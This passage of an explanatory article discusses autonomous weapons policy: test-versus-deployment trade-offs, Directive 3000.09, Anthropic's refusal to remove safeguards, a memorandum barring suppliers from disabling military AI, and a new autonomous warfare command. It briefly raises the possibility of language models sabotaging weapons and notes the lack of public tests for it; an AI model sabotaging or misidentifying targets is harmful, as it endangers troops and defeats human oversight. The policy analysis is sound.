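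Suppose that another month of testing would delay a defence that would save six soldiers in that month, but might reveal a fault that would otherwise kill 40 friendly troops. Fielding the weapon at once saves more lives on average if the chance of such a fault is below 15 percent, while waiting saves more if the chance is higher. Decision-makers rarely know this chance and can learn it mainly through testing. A small, closely watched first deployment could give some soldiers the weapon sooner while limiting the harm from a fault.

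Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's 2023 revision and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, isn't very worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that the military can be trusted to want reliable weapons, though he also thinks Congress should legally require human judgement over the use of force. Armed forces have a stronger incentive to avoid killing their own troops than to avoid most other errors, as the decision not to field the LOCAAS suggests. But that incentive wasn't enough to get known transponder problems fixed before 2003.

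Wood and Hamilton want faster reviews but warn against careless cuts, because many rules that look pointless were introduced after accidents, some of them deadly. Ramos goes further and argues that more data and computing power won't give software the judgement that close combat needs. If Ramos is right, a weapon could do well on a test range and still be unfit for a street where both sides are fighting. This argument supports different rules for different settings, with quicker approval for use over open water than in a town. The directive already allows for this because it requires reviews to consider the intended environment.

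### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

Early in 2026 Anthropic, which supplies the Claude AI models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off the company's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

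Anthropic hadn't refused all military work. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

The Pentagon holds that the law and the chain of command should determine how forces use AI. An official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official also said that a human operator has always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09, but the directive's 2023 text does not require this. It requires appropriate human judgement and allows for weapons that select their own targets.

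A serious military argument against letting a supplier set limits is that soldiers who depend on a system can't have a company switch it off during a battle. Trump's memorandum, which names no company, requires agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

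The argument for a supplier's limits on how its model is used is that its engineers may know the model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Reluctance to put a language model in charge of a weapon is also understandable, given the lack of public tests for sabotage. "Any lawful use" is a weak safeguard for friendly troops because a lawful weapon can still shoot at them. But one company's refusal has limited effect if the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere and use it without better testing.

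The ban on remote shutdown could affect the risk of friendly fire. If a supplier discovered that its model mistook allied vehicles for targets, it would have to persuade the military to disable every copy, because it couldn't do so on its own authority. This arrangement is safe only if someone in the military can receive the warning and act on it within minutes, including at night and in the middle of an operation.

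### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare on 30 September. Oliverio (2026) writes in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to deal with a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress before the end of 2026 and to propose a commander by 7 January 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the planning memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

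The command's mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and bring the services and industry together. This could reduce friendly fire if every service's drones get the same means of identifying each other, unlike the transponders of 2013, which were developed separately. But if they all run the same software, one fault could affect thousands of weapons at once.

Responsibility for testing is unsettled. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing weapons. Other combatant commands are responsible only for using weapons as the testers and reviewers approved them. Hegseth wants the new command to have powers like a service's, so if it buys and modifies its own drones, a revised directive will have to make someone there responsible for testing them.
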